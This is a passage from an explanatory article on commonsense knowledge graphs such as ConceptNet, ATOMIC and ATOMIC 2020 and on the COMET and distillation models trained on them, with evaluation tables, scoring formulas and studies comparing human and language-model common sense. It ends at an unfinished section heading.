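Several groups still extracted graphs from text, and each found some way to filter or rank the results. WebChild, from 2014, links every word to one of WordNet's meanings, so "lead" the metal and "lead" for a dog are separate terms. ConceptNet seldom separates a word's meanings. Quasimodo, from 2019, takes its material from search logs and question forums. These are good sources because someone who asks why cats purr already assumes that they do. Quasimodo's weakness is that its links are worded inconsistently. It has 78,636 different relations, including "cook faster", so a program that looks for one phrasing will miss others with the same meaning.

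TransOMCS, from 2020, is the clearest example of a large graph with low quality. It has about 18.5 million triples, but people accepted only 42 per cent of those sampled for the comparison in *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*. If the sample is representative, nearly 8 million triples are acceptable, which is dozens of times the number of ConceptNet's English edges about uses, places, causes, goals and qualities combined. On a strict definition of coverage, TransOMCS therefore does better than ConceptNet. But a program has no way to identify the acceptable triples, and many of them may be trivial or nearly identical to each other.

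The most careful of these projects is Ascent and its successor Ascent++. The evaluation of Ascent splits quality into typicality, meaning that an assertion holds for most instances of a concept, and salience, meaning that most people would think of it more or less at once. "Lions have kidneys" is typical but not salient, and "lions attack people" is probably the reverse. By these measures Ascent beat even ConceptNet on precision in its developers' own test. *Refined Commonsense Knowledge from Large-Scale Web Contents* (2021) compares the two versions:

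| | Ascent | Ascent++ |
|---|---|---|
| Typical, among the ten best assertions per concept | 87.6% | 93.6% |
| Typical, random assertions | 65.6% | 82.0% |
| Salient, random assertions | 40.6% | 44.6% |

Better filtering made randomly sampled assertions much more likely to be true, but it did little to improve their salience. More than half of the graph's assertions about a concept still wouldn't occur to most people. Some of these could be the unspoken facts that a program needs, and others are odd remarks from the web.

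Reporting bias survives the filters too. Ascent++ lists "murder is common" as an assertion, with a typicality of 0.33. The program found it 26 times, 18 times as "common" and 8 times as "commonplace". It also kept the qualifiers "at the time" and "in today's society", which a plain triple would omit. These suggest that many of the writers were describing a particular period or place, and that others were complaining about their own.

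### More situations than sentences

Even a perfect harvest would run into arithmetic. Consider the fact that a polyester shirt is no substitute for lettuce in a salad. Suppose a program has to know, for 5,000 ordinary things and 200 uses, whether one thing can stand in for another. Then the number of facts is

5,000 × 5,000 × 200 = 5 billion

Open Mind Common Sense collected a little over a million sentences in more than a decade. If the answer can also depend on ten circumstances that either hold or don't, such as whether the thing is wet, broken or frozen, the number of cases is multiplied by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, from about 5 billion to about 5 trillion.

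The usual reply is that general rules can produce the answers, so nobody needs to store them. A knowledge base could record whether each of the 5,000 things has each of 50 properties, such as being edible, and which of those properties each use requires. A single rule would then cover every case by accepting a thing for a use if it has all the required properties. A shirt isn't edible, so it can't go in the salad. This takes 260,000 statements instead of 5 billion, with 250,000 for the things and 10,000 for the uses.

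The reply is right about the arithmetic, but it depends on knowledge that the graphs have little of. ConceptNet has about 9,000 English edges for qualities. Few volunteers would think to type that shirts are inedible, for the same reason that few writers mention it. A triple also can't express the rule itself, so a programmer must supply it separately. The rule has to use the right properties. Chocolate is edible but a poor substitute for lettuce, so somebody has to add a requirement about taste, then perhaps one about texture, and each addition has its own exceptions. Most of the 5 billion questions will never come up, but nobody can tell in advance which ones will.

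### How much of common sense do people share?

All of these measures depend on there being an agreed body of knowledge for a graph to cover. In 2024 Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts tested that assumption in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*. They collected 4,407 claims, including 581 from ConceptNet, such as "A ball is round", and 697 from ATOMIC. The rest came from news articles, political campaign emails, books of aphorisms and people who wrote claims on request. Each of 2,046 online workers, nearly all in the United States, saw 50 of the claims and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

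Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, set out how the scoring works. If *d* is the share of people who agree with a claim, its consensus is

*c* = 2 × |*d* − 0.5|

This is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they all agree or all disagree. Awareness, *a*, is the share who correctly predict the majority's view. The claim's overall score, which they call its commonsensicality, combines the two:

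*m* = √(*c* × *a*)

Nineteen of 22 people agreed with the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country", so *c* is 0.73. Twenty-one of the 22 expected most others to agree, so *a* is 0.95 and *m* is 0.83.

Plainly worded claims about the physical world scored highest as common sense, and claims about technology and science scored higher than those about history and philosophy. Raters' age, sex, income and politics made little difference to how closely their answers matched everyone else's, but their skill at reading other people's emotions did matter. *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, from the researchers' laboratory, CSSLab at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that people systematically overestimated how many others shared a religious belief but judged agreement on technical topics almost perfectly.

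*Common sense is not actually very common*, an article on the study, reports that about 44 per cent of the claims passed a threshold of 75 per cent agreement, but only 6.6 per cent had everyone's agreement. The second figure makes disagreement look greater than it is, because each claim had about 23 raters and one careless or contrary answer is enough to break unanimity. If 95 per cent of the population accepts a claim, 23 random people will all accept it only 31 per cent of the time (0.95²³ ≈ 0.31).

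Whiting and Watts also asked how large a group shares a whole set of beliefs. Nobody could rate all 4,407 claims, so they trained a program on the 102,300 real ratings to predict the missing ones, then searched 50 of the claims for groups of people with the same answers. Ruomeng Liu's 2024 slides, *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, report that only about 8 per cent of people shared a quarter of the claims, and almost nobody shared half. CSSLab's *Commonsensicality* concludes that what counts as common sense depends largely on the individual. But shared sets should be small when many separate judgments have to coincide. If 81 per cent of people accepted each of twelve claims, and their opinions on each claim were independent, only about 8 per cent would accept all twelve.

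The mixture of claims also matters, because more than a third came from news, campaign emails and aphorisms, including "Abolish the police is an extreme stance taken by democrats". No commonsense graph is meant to cover statements like that. The study gives good reason to doubt that common sense is one fixed list, but it doesn't show that people disagree about whether balls are round. Its most useful result for graph builders is probably that people agree most about concrete physical facts, where the idea of a shared list works best.

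### Language models answer the same questions

Nguyen and colleagues gave the 4,407 claims to 35 language models and scored each model as if it were another human rater. A model did well if it agreed with the human majority and correctly predicted what that majority would say. The best, an open model called Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5 per cent of the people, but 25 of the 35 models scored below the median person. Within families of models, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about 8.6 points, but stronger models in general, as judged by how well users liked their answers, didn't score reliably higher. That correlation was weak and not statistically significant.

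Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and a low score is weak evidence of what they knew. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the claim "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but predicted that most people would agree with it. It lost credit for disagreeing and gained credit for the prediction. Twelve of the 21 human raters had agreed, so two changed votes would have reversed the "right" view. Almost all the models scored significantly higher when the researchers used only claims about facts or the physical world, the kind that a graph like ConceptNet is mainly for.

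In a second test, the researchers treated each model as a whole population, so a 90 per cent probability of "yes" counted as 90 per cent of people agreeing. They then scored each claim for that population and compared the scores with those from real people. The best model's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.43, and GPT-4o's at 0.13. Two random halves of the human raters correlated at 0.60, and even this comparison favours the models, because each half has only about 12 ratings per claim. Many models put nearly all their probability on one answer, perhaps because of the training that makes them helpful to users, so their simulated populations were far more unanimous than real ones. These results are a reason for caution when using a language model to estimate what most people believe.

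### Other languages and other customs

The raters were also a narrow group. All spoke English, about 80 per cent were white, and 62 per cent had at least a four-year degree. When everyday knowledge depends on custom, as with tipping, their agreement is weak evidence that other people would agree.

ConceptNet has sizeable vocabularies in 83 languages, but most of the non-English material is dictionary vocabulary, and only a few languages have sentences from volunteers. A program can follow a translation link from a word in another language to its English equivalent and use the facts stored there. This works for facts about nets and fish, but the facts about restaurants include American customs such as tipping the waiter.

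Since 2023 several projects have collected cultural knowledge directly. CANDLE takes it from web pages, CultureAtlas from Wikipedia, CultureBank from TikTok and Reddit, and Mango from language models. Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, object that these mostly store isolated facts, while many customs are sequences, such as the steps from a proposal to a wedding in Indonesia. They had GPT-4o write such sequences for China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan, on 65 everyday subjects from breakfast to funerals:

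1. The model writes "if this, then that" statements for a subject and country. A statement links two actions by one of five relations, for example what a person needs to do beforehand or how others react.
2. For each statement about what someone does next, the model fills in the steps between the two actions and then continues from the second.
3. A program compares each new action with those already in the graph and merges it with an existing one if the two are similar enough.
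4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 three times.

They did this in English for all five countries and again in the main language of the other four, producing 37,363 English statements and 16,709 in the other languages. Two native speakers per country then judged samples. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers, with English first and the local language second.

| Country | Specific to the country | Correct | Chain of steps makes sense |
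|---|---|---|---|
| England | 40.0 | 96.6 | 82.9 |
| China | 80.8 / 59.1 | 86.9 / 85.2 | 70.2 / 59.9 |
| Egypt | 56.9 / 13.4 | 89.2 / 82.8 | 96.1 / 89.9 |
| Japan | 72.7 / 55.9 | 88.3 / 83.4 | 42.9 / 63.9 |
| Indonesia | 40.0 / 42.1 | 81.0 / 70.7 | 72.2 / 73.9 |

The statements were mostly correct, but many would be just as true elsewhere. English statements scored higher on correctness than local-language ones in all four countries, although the Japanese chains made more sense in Japanese. With two judges per country, small differences such as Indonesia's are not meaningful. Egypt's is hard to dismiss, because only 13.4 per cent of the Arabic statements described anything particularly Egyptian, against 56.9 per cent of the English ones.

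Tonga and colleagues attribute the advantage of English to the smaller amount of training text in other languages. Reporting bias may also contribute. People who write in English about an Egyptian wedding are often explaining it to outsiders, so they have to mention things every Egyptian knows, which a writer in Arabic can leave out. If reporting bias does contribute, adding more Arabic text would help less than expected, and the English version would tend to record what visitors find striking. A single graph per country is also coarse. IndoCulture, a test of cultural knowledge that people wrote by hand, covers eleven provinces of Indonesia alone.

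## Teaching language models to write new assertions

Another way to fill the gaps is to train a program on a graph's existing triples so that it can judge or write triples that nobody entered. AnalogySpace was an early example, but it could only score terms that were already in its table. Neural networks can handle any phrase made of words they know.

### Scoring triples that nobody entered

Researchers call the task of predicting a graph's missing triples knowledge base completion. In 2016 Li, Taheri and colleagues, in *Commonsense Knowledge Base Completion*, trained several networks to score any triple. One of the best works like this:

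1. Average the embeddings of the words in each term, so that a phrase like "get pruny skin" becomes one list of numbers.
2. Pass each list through a small trainable layer, which gives *u*₁ for the first term and *u*₂ for the second.
3. Combine the two lists using a table of numbers *M*ᵣ that belongs to the relation.
4. Convert the result into a number between 0 and 1.

score = *u*₁ᵀ *M*ᵣ *u*₂, and *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−score))

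The table holds one number for every pairing of an entry in the first list with an entry in the second. Suppose, with invented figures, that "net" is (0.9, 0.1) and "catch fish" is (0.2, 0.8), and that the table for UsedFor has a 4 for the pairing of the first entry of *u*₁ with the second entry of *u*₂, and zeros elsewhere. The score for (net, UsedFor, catch fish) is 0.9 × 4 × 0.8 = 2.88, so *p* is about 0.95. With the terms swapped, the score is 0.2 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.08 and *p* is about 0.52. The cosine between two embeddings is the same in both directions, so it can't make this distinction.

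Training also needs false triples, which ConceptNet doesn't supply. Li and colleagues made them by replacing one part of a true triple with the matching part of another, which might produce (net, UsedFor, get pruny skin). They trained on 100,000 triples from Open Mind Common Sense and tested on the 1,200 with the highest weights, mixed with 1,200 false ones. The best networks classified about 92 per cent correctly. A person who classified 100 similar triples got 95 per cent right, and a program that only looked for the most similar training triple got 83.5 per cent.

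The scores look sensible on easy cases. In examples from TTIC, the Chicago institute that hosts the program, (drive fast, Causes, accident) gets 0.99 and (gift, AtLocation, birthday party) gets 0.94. But the network also gave 0.72 to (bus, CapableOf, low cost), which it had assembled from a Wikipedia sentence, even though low cost is a quality a bus service may have and CapableOf is meant for things a bus can do.

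Jastrzębski, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018), in *Commonsense mining as knowledge base completion?*, found that the 92 per cent came largely from near-copies. For 65 per cent of the test triples, the closest match in the training data had the same relation and slightly different wording, such as (egg, IsA, type of food) for (egg, IsA, food). Another 22 per cent were minor rewordings under a different relation, for a total of 87 per cent. In a random sample of ConceptNet, the total was 31 per cent. The choice of test triples probably explains the difference, since a fact gets a high weight when many people type it, and many people will phrase it in several ways.

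They then sorted the test triples by distance from the training data and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. One of Li and colleagues' networks scored 0.95 on the nearest third and 0.72 on the farthest. A simpler network that considered the parts of a triple only two at a time fell less, from 0.92 to 0.82. Even a network that only checked separately whether each term suited the relation scored 0.79 overall. Swapping parts at random often produces a triple whose terms don't suit the relation, so a program can reject it without knowing any particular fact.

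### ATOMIC

These programs could only judge triples that something else had proposed, and the triples they learned from were mostly about objects. *ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) is a graph about events and people. Each of its triples starts with an event, such as "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee", and nine relations cover what usually comes before and after. In the relation names, "x" refers to the person who acts and "o" to others.

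| Relation | What it records | Example event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| xIntent | Why X does it | X makes Y's coffee | to be helpful |
| xNeed | What X must do first | X makes Y's coffee | put the coffee in the filter |
| xAttr | How X comes across | X makes Y's coffee | helpful, deferential |
| xEffect | What happens to X | X makes Y's coffee | gets thanked |
| xWant | What X then wants to do | X pays Y a compliment | chat with Y |
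| xReact | How X feels | X pays Y a compliment | good |
| oReact | How others feel | X pays Y a compliment | flattered |
| oWant | What others then want to do | X pays Y a compliment | return the compliment |
| oEffect | What happens to others | X pays Y a compliment | smiles |

The researchers took about 24,000 common events from stories, books, Google's phrase counts and Wiktionary's idioms. They replaced people's names with PersonX and PersonY, and put a blank where a detail was rare, as in "drinks ___ in the morning". Three workers decided who was who in events with more than one person, because "PersonX breaks PersonX's arm" and "PersonX breaks PersonY's arm" have different consequences.

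Other paid workers then filled in a form for each event, with questions such as "Does PersonX typically need to do anything before this event?" Up to three people answered each question, and each could give up to four answers in their own words. Sap and colleagues chose free text because a long list of categories would take time to learn and couldn't cover everything people might say. They used workers rather than web pages because of reporting bias. The workers produced 877,108 triples, and other workers who checked a sample judged 86.2 per cent of it valid. Validity ranged from 78 per cent for answers about how PersonX comes across to 95 per cent for answers about how PersonX feels.

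Phrases written as free text rarely repeat. ATOMIC has about 310,000 different phrases, and only about 15 per cent of them appear more than once. Malaviya, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019), in *Commonsense Knowledge Base Completion with Structural and Semantic Context*, point out that it has about 18 times as many terms as a standard test graph drawn from Freebase, a database of encyclopedic facts. Methods that predict links between existing terms have little information to use when most terms have a single link. A program that could write the second term itself wouldn't need those links.

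### COMET

Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, built such a program by continuing the training of a language model that had already learned from a large amount of text. This makes COMET a knowledge model. The model they started with was GPT, an early predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write each triple as one sequence of words, with the first term, then the relation, then the second term. For ConceptNet the relation becomes ordinary words, so IsA turns into "is a". For ATOMIC it is a new symbol whose meaning the model has to learn.
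2. Give the model the first term and the relation, and have it predict the second term one word at a time.
3. Adjust the model's settings to make the correct words more probable.
4. After training, give the model a new first term and a relation, and let it write the second term.

The quantity that step 3 reduces is the loss:

*L* = −Σ log *P*(word | all the words before it)

The sum covers only the words of the second term. For example, if the triple is (take a nap, Causes, have energy) and the model gives "have" a probability of 0.5 and then "energy" a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.2 ≈ 2.30. If training raises the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.6, the loss falls to about 0.73. The model also becomes more likely to give sensible answers for events it has never seen, because all the triples share the parameters that training adjusts.

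Five workers judged each answer for 100 ATOMIC events not in the training data. When COMET gave only its most probable answer, they accepted 77.5 per cent, against 86.2 per cent for answers that people had written. When it gave ten answers per question, the rate fell to 56.5 per cent, partly because the other nine answers are wrong when the right answer is "none". The best model that Sap and colleagues had trained reached 47.9 per cent with ten answers. Typical good answers from COMET were that someone who gives another person pills does it to help, and that someone who starts shopping will later want to go home. A bad one was that someone who spoils another person rotten does it to be mean.

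On ConceptNet, people accepted 91.7 per cent of the triples COMET wrote. That is less impressive than it sounds, because Bosselut and colleagues took their test questions from the same 1,200 high-weight triples that Jastrzębski and colleagues had examined, most of which had a near-copy in the training data. About 59 per cent of COMET's triples were new, but some only shortened an old one, such as (doctor, CapableOf, save life), written after training on "save person life". Others, such as (bird bone, HasProperty, fragile), had no close match in the training data. The ATOMIC result is more reliable, because Sap and colleagues had put events that began with the same two main words in the same part of the data.

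Pretraining on ordinary text greatly improved COMET's output. The only training triple about mangoes was that people use them for salsa, yet COMET wrote that a mango is a fruit, while an identical network without pretraining wrote that it is a spice. Human judges also rated the network without pretraining lower, at 83.5 per cent on ConceptNet. On automatic measures, that network did about as well with all the ATOMIC triples as COMET did with a tenth of them. Much of what COMET writes therefore comes from the pretraining text, and training on the graph mainly teaches it which kinds of statement to write.

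### ATOMIC 2020

The next version of the graph was built with this purpose in mind. *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* assumes, rather than shows, that graphs built by hand will never cover every situation a program might encounter, though this fits the earlier arithmetic about shirts and salads. The researchers therefore judged a graph partly by what a language model can learn from it, and collected facts that language models of the time could not already supply.

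The graph, also called ATOMIC 2020, has 1.33 million triples and 23 relations. Nine relations come from ATOMIC, seven concern physical things, and seven connect events. Most of the triples came from four sources:

- About 911,000 describe people's reactions, reasons and plans. Of these, 877,000 are from ATOMIC and workers wrote the rest.
- Workers wrote about 130,000 on the uses of objects, including odd ones. They first named things a person would need for an event, then suggested a creative use for each, such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat.
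- About 107,000 give reasons why something might not happen. Workers saw a statement such as "PersonX wants to adopt a cat but can't" and explained why. X might be allergic, or the landlord might not allow pets. The instructions ruled out death as a reason, since it would work for everything.
- The researchers chose about 172,000 triples from ConceptNet and gave some of them a different relation.

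The third group comes closer than anything in ConceptNet to recording exceptions to a default generalization, but each reason is still a short phrase and may have exceptions of its own.

The 172,000 triples are about 5 per cent of ConceptNet's English triples. The researchers dropped relations such as RelatedTo and IsA, along with dictionary material. They also dropped triples with a weight of 0.5 or less, because people in a trial had found them unreliable. For three relations, including CapableOf and HasProperty, workers also checked triples one by one and removed invalid or prejudiced descriptions of people.

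In the comparison where ConceptNet's commonsense part scored 89 per cent and TransOMCS 42, workers accepted 91.3 per cent of ATOMIC 2020's triples and 88.5 per cent of ATOMIC's, a difference that was not statistically significant. For triples about the uses of objects, they accepted fewer from ATOMIC 2020 (82.3 per cent) than from ConceptNet (96.3 per cent), probably because they found some of ATOMIC 2020's creative uses far-fetched.

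To compare coverage, the researchers matched the four graphs' relations by hand, simplified the wording of the terms, and counted how many of each graph's triples also appeared in the others.

| Triples from | Found in ATOMIC | Found in ConceptNet | Found in TransOMCS | Found in ATOMIC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC | – | 0.1% | 0.0% | 100% |
| ConceptNet | 0.3% | – | 7.6% | 47.8% |
| TransOMCS | 0.0% | 0.3% | – | 0.4% |
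| ATOMIC 2020 | 60.1% | 8.9% | 1.3% | – |

ATOMIC 2020 has the widest coverage here because it includes ATOMIC and part of ConceptNet. ATOMIC and ConceptNet barely overlap, since ATOMIC is about people's behaviour and ConceptNet is mostly about things. TransOMCS has many times more triples than the commonsense part of ConceptNet, but contains only 7.6 per cent of that part's triples.

The main experiment trained language models on each graph and tested them on first terms they had not seen in training. People judged 5,000 answers for each model and graph. The table gives the percentage they accepted.

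| Graph | GPT-2 XL, no training on the graph | GPT-2 XL, trained | BART, trained | GPT-3, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 | 36.6 | 72.5 | 84.5 | 73.0 |
| ATOMIC | 38.3 | 64.1 | 83.1 | – |
| ConceptNet | 50.3 | 74.5 | 75.5 | – |
| TransOMCS | 28.7 | 26.9 | 23.8 | – |

BART has about 400 million parameters and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. BART beat GPT-3 by 11.5 points after training on over a million triples from the graph, while GPT-3 was given five examples of each relation in its prompt. Because of this difference, the result shows that the graph helped models of 2020 a great deal, but not that BART had more knowledge than GPT-3.

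A version of BART trained only on the graph reached 54.9 per cent, about 30 points below the version first trained on ordinary text. On the relation for what might prevent an event, GPT-2 XL got 1.3 per cent right without training on the graph, while the BART trained on both text and the graph got 85 per cent. The researchers suggest that the model may already have had much of this knowledge and learned from the triples how to express it.

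In the ConceptNet row, no first term appeared in both the training and the test data. People accepted only about 75 per cent of the answers, compared with 91.7 per cent for COMET, even though the models were larger or newer than the one COMET started with. The raters and the test differed too, so near-copies may not account for the whole gap. The TransOMCS row shows that a large but inaccurate graph didn't help at all.

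### Symbolic knowledge distillation

A year later, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) reversed the order in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, having GPT-3 write the graph and using people only to judge samples of it. In ordinary distillation, a small "student" model learns to copy the numerical predictions of a large "teacher". Here the student learns from sentences the teacher has written, which people can read and filter first. The work covered the seven ATOMIC 2020 relations that concern the causes and effects of an event for the person who acts, including what might prevent the event.

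1. The researchers picked 100 good events from ATOMIC 2020. Each prompt showed GPT-3 ten of them, chosen at random, and asked for another. This gave 165,000 different events.
2. For each event and relation, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-3 wrote ten answers. The prompts put the relation into words, so a question about what X had to do first ended with "For this to happen, X needed to". After the researchers removed duplicates, 6.46 million triples were left.
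3. People marked 10,000 of these triples as acceptable or not. With most of those judgments, the researchers trained a second program, the critic, to predict what people would accept.
4. The critic scored every triple, and the researchers threw out those below a chosen cut-off.

In their notation, the filtered teacher is

*P*(*x*) ∝ *P*ₗ(*x* | *p*) · *A*(*x*)

where *P*ₗ is the probability that GPT-3 writes the triple *x* when given the prompt *p*, and *A*(*x*) is 1 if the critic accepts the triple and 0 if it doesn't.

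| Graph | Accepted by people | Triples | Triples left after removing similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people (same 7 relations) | 86.8% | 0.6 million | 0.56 million |
| GPT-3, unfiltered | 78.5% | 6.5 million | 4.38 million |
| GPT-3, mildest filter | 88.4% | 5.1 million | 3.68 million |
| GPT-3, strictest filter | 96.4% | 2.5 million | 2.00 million |

The strictest filter left a graph four times the size of the human-written one and almost ten percentage points more accurate. West and colleagues estimate that GPT-3's 6.46 million triples cost about $6,000, compared with roughly $40,000 for the 0.6 million that people wrote.

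GPT-3 itself had not improved. When it had to answer questions from the human graph, people accepted 73.3 per cent of its answers, almost the same as in the 2020 study. The gain came from discarding answers. The critic removed odd events, such as someone having a fire in the bath, and contradictions, such as a person who can't find a shirt and is therefore wearing one. To catch a contradiction, it had to compare the two terms. Most of the networks in the completion experiments got little practice at this, because random swaps rarely produce anything so close to making sense.

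The machine's graph is more varied in total, but not in proportion to its size. The last column counts triples whose wording isn't too close to another answer to the same question. The machine has many more of these, but they make up about 92 per cent of the human triples, compared with 68 per cent of GPT-3's, or 80 per cent after the strictest filter. GPT-3 repeated itself a great deal for some relations. Its million or so triples about how X feels use only about 2,000 different answers, while 62,000 human triples use about 12,000. Most of the variety in the machine's graph comes from its many events and its longer answers, especially the reasons why something might not happen.

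West and colleagues then trained GPT-2 XL on each version and tested it on 1,000 questions about new events from ATOMIC 2020.

| Model | Answers that people accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no training on a graph | 45.1% |
| GPT-3 | 73.3% |
| GPT-2 XL, trained on GPT-3's unfiltered graph | 78.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, trained on the human graph | 81.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, trained on the strictly filtered graph | 87.5% |

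The student model outperformed its teacher, GPT-3, even without a filter, although GPT-3 is about a hundred times larger. West and colleagues suggest that some of GPT-3's mistakes may not carry over to the student, and that the student may benefit from doing only one kind of task, but they didn't test either explanation.

These results cover a third of ATOMIC 2020's relations and none of those about physical objects, which people can less easily judge from their experience of other people. Acceptance is also a judgment of plausibility, because nobody can look up whether a person who is not well liked feels lonely. The evidence on prejudice is thin. The researchers read 100 triples and found one with adult content and nothing else seriously harmful. With a sample that small, the rate of prejudiced triples could still be as high as about 3 per cent, or nearly 200,000 triples in the full graph.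 COMET's output about religious groups shows why a sample of 100 isn't enough.

### Graphs that models write now

By 2026, researchers were using language models for more of the construction of these resources. The 38 million encyclopedic triples and the cultural graphs of Tonga and colleagues both came from language models. Li, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *PCoKG*, used models at nearly every stage to build a version of ATOMIC in which the answer depends on who is acting. They added one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types to each triple, though many psychologists criticize that scheme.

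Three language models first rated how differently the Myers-Briggs personality types would respond to each event from ATOMIC 2020, and the researchers kept the questions about these events that all three rated highly. Another model then answered each question while playing a given type. Two more instances argued over whether the answer suited the type, and a third decided. If the third rejected the answer, the answering model tried again using the third's comments. This produced 521,316 entries. In one, an "ENFP" locks a friend's keys in the friend's car for fun, while an "INTJ" does it to measure the friend's response time.

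Three psychology students rated 1,440 entries from 0 to 2, and the averages were 1.78 for coherence and 1.63 for fit with the personality type. The students judged fit against the theory, and nobody asked people of each type what they would do. The graph therefore records how language models describe the types, and the entry about the INTJ with the stopwatch seems exaggerated. Small models trained on the graph reproduced its held-out answers much better than larger models given one example. Since a model wrote those answers, the test mostly measures how well the small models learned that model's style.

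*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) uses a model more sparingly. The researchers needed ordinary facts about things, to train systems to notice when a picture contradicts those facts. They took most of them from image descriptions and existing knowledge bases. They found no reliable record of causes and folklore in either source, so they had a language model write those facts, which make up about 8 per cent of the training material. This is a sensible approach, but it means the model supplies the facts that are hardest to check against other sources.

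### What the graph adds

If a language model can write the graph, a program could query the model directly instead of using the graph. *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* recommended collecting knowledge that language models can't already express, and by that standard a graph adds nothing for the model that wrote it. It can still help a smaller model, as GPT-2 XL's results show. GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, so the size of the gain in 2021 is a poor guide to how much a graph would add today.

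People can still check and delete answers that are written down in advance, and a filter can reject doubtful triples before anyone relies on them. Filtering is harder when a program queries a model directly, because a strict filter may reject every answer. West and colleagues left GPT-3 plus the critic out of their last test for this reason.

Symbolic knowledge distillation used 10,000 human judgments to build its filter, which raised the accuracy of millions of model-written triples. *PCoKG* used language models as filters instead. These can catch a mistake that one model makes by chance, but if they all learned the same mistake from similar text, they will probably all accept it.

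Repetition is weaker evidence for an assertion when a language model writes it. If 22 volunteers enter the same fact, it has 22 separate sources, but 22 copies from one model show only that the model assigns the triple a high probability. A model-written graph could carry weights in the same format as ConceptNet's, but a program that added them together would count one source many times.

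## Whether adding the graph improved language systems

Running the same program with and without a graph tests the graph's value more directly than counting its errors and gaps. Researchers have done this with word embeddings, question-answering systems and, more recently, robots.

### Pulling linked words together

The simplest use involves no reasoning. ConceptNet's developers made Numberbatch, the embeddings they later tried to de-bias, by changing the numbers in word2vec and GloVe so that words with a link in the graph became more alike. The technique, called retrofitting, comes from a 2015 paper by Faruqui and colleagues. It looks for the lists of numbers that make this total as small as possible:

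Ψ = Σᵢ [ *α*ᵢ |*q*ᵢ − *q̂*ᵢ|² + Σⱼ *β*ᵢⱼ |*q*ᵢ − *q*ⱼ|² ]

- *q̂*ᵢ is the original list for word *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the new one.
- |*q*ᵢ − *q̂*ᵢ|² is the squared distance between the two, so the total grows as a word moves away from its original position. *α*ᵢ sets how much this matters.
- |*q*ᵢ − *q*ⱼ|² is the squared distance between word *i* and a word *j* that the graph links to it. The inner sum covers all such neighbours.
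- *β*ᵢⱼ sets how strongly a link pulls. Speer and colleagues set it according to ConceptNet's weights.

If all the other words stay where they are, the best position for one word is a weighted average of its original list and its neighbours' lists:

*q*ᵢ = (*α*ᵢ *q̂*ᵢ + Σⱼ *β*ᵢⱼ *q*ⱼ) / (*α*ᵢ + Σⱼ *β*ᵢⱼ)

Suppose, with invented figures, that "net" starts at (0.2, 0.8), near words about computers, with *α* = 1. The graph links it to "fish" at (0.9, 0.1) with *β* = 2 and to "trap" at (0.7, 0.3) with *β* = 1. Its first coordinate becomes (0.2 + 2 × 0.9 + 0.7) / 4 ≈ 0.68 and its second (0.8 + 2 × 0.1 + 0.3) / 4 ≈ 0.33. The cosine between "net" and "fish" rises from 0.35 to 0.94. The vectors of neighbouring words change too, so the program goes through the whole vocabulary repeatedly.

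A word that the original embeddings lack gets *α* = 0, so its list is the average of its neighbours' lists. The Czech *studený* can therefore get a useful list from its link to "cold", even though the original embeddings were not trained on Czech text. Retrofitting also pulls every word towards very well-connected words such as "person", so the developers then subtracted the average list from every word's list. They applied these steps to word2vec and GloVe separately, then merged the results.

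The formula uses the strength of a link but not its label, so a UsedFor link pulls two words together in the same way as a Synonym link. The graph's millions of vague and dictionary links can therefore be useful here, even though they are of little use as everyday facts.

Speer and colleagues tested Numberbatch on lists of word pairs that people had ranked by how closely the two words are related. On a standard measure of agreement between rankings, where 1 is an exact match and around 0 means the rankings have nothing in common, Numberbatch scored 0.87 on common words and 0.60 on rare ones. It beat the other embeddings on all four English lists by more than the margin of error.

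They also tried 374 analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. For "fire is to hot as ice is to cold", write the words in order as *a*₁, *b*₁, *a*₂ and *b*₂. The program chose the pair *a*₂, *b*₂ with the highest value of

*s* = *a*₁ · *a*₂ + *b*₁ · *b*₂ + *w*₁ (*b*₂ − *a*₂) · (*b*₁ − *a*₁) + *w*₂ (*b*₂ − *b*₁) · (*a*₂ − *a*₁)

The first two products raise the score of pairs whose words are related to the words in the question. The third compares the difference between fire and hot with the difference between ice and cold, and the fourth compares the difference between fire and ice with the difference between hot and cold. The developers used the odd-numbered questions to choose *w*₁ and *w*₂ separately for each set of embeddings.

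| System | SAT analogies correct |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 48.6% |
| SuperSim, 2013 | 54.8% |
| Latent Relational Analysis, 2006 | 56.1% |
| Numberbatch | 56.1% |
| Average college applicant | 57.0% |

Numberbatch got 58.8 per cent on the even-numbered questions, so the choice of *w*₁ and *w*₂ doesn't explain its score. With so few questions, the plausible range is 51 to 61 per cent, too wide to rank the top three systems. Latent Relational Analysis took nine days of web searching to get the same result.

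The advantage disappeared on the Story Cloze Test, in which a program reads four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. Numberbatch picked the ending whose words were closest to the rest of the story and was right 59.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Embeddings made without ConceptNet did just as well. Knowing which words are related helps a program reject an ending that changes the subject, but doesn't help it work out what would happen next.

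### The contests of 2018

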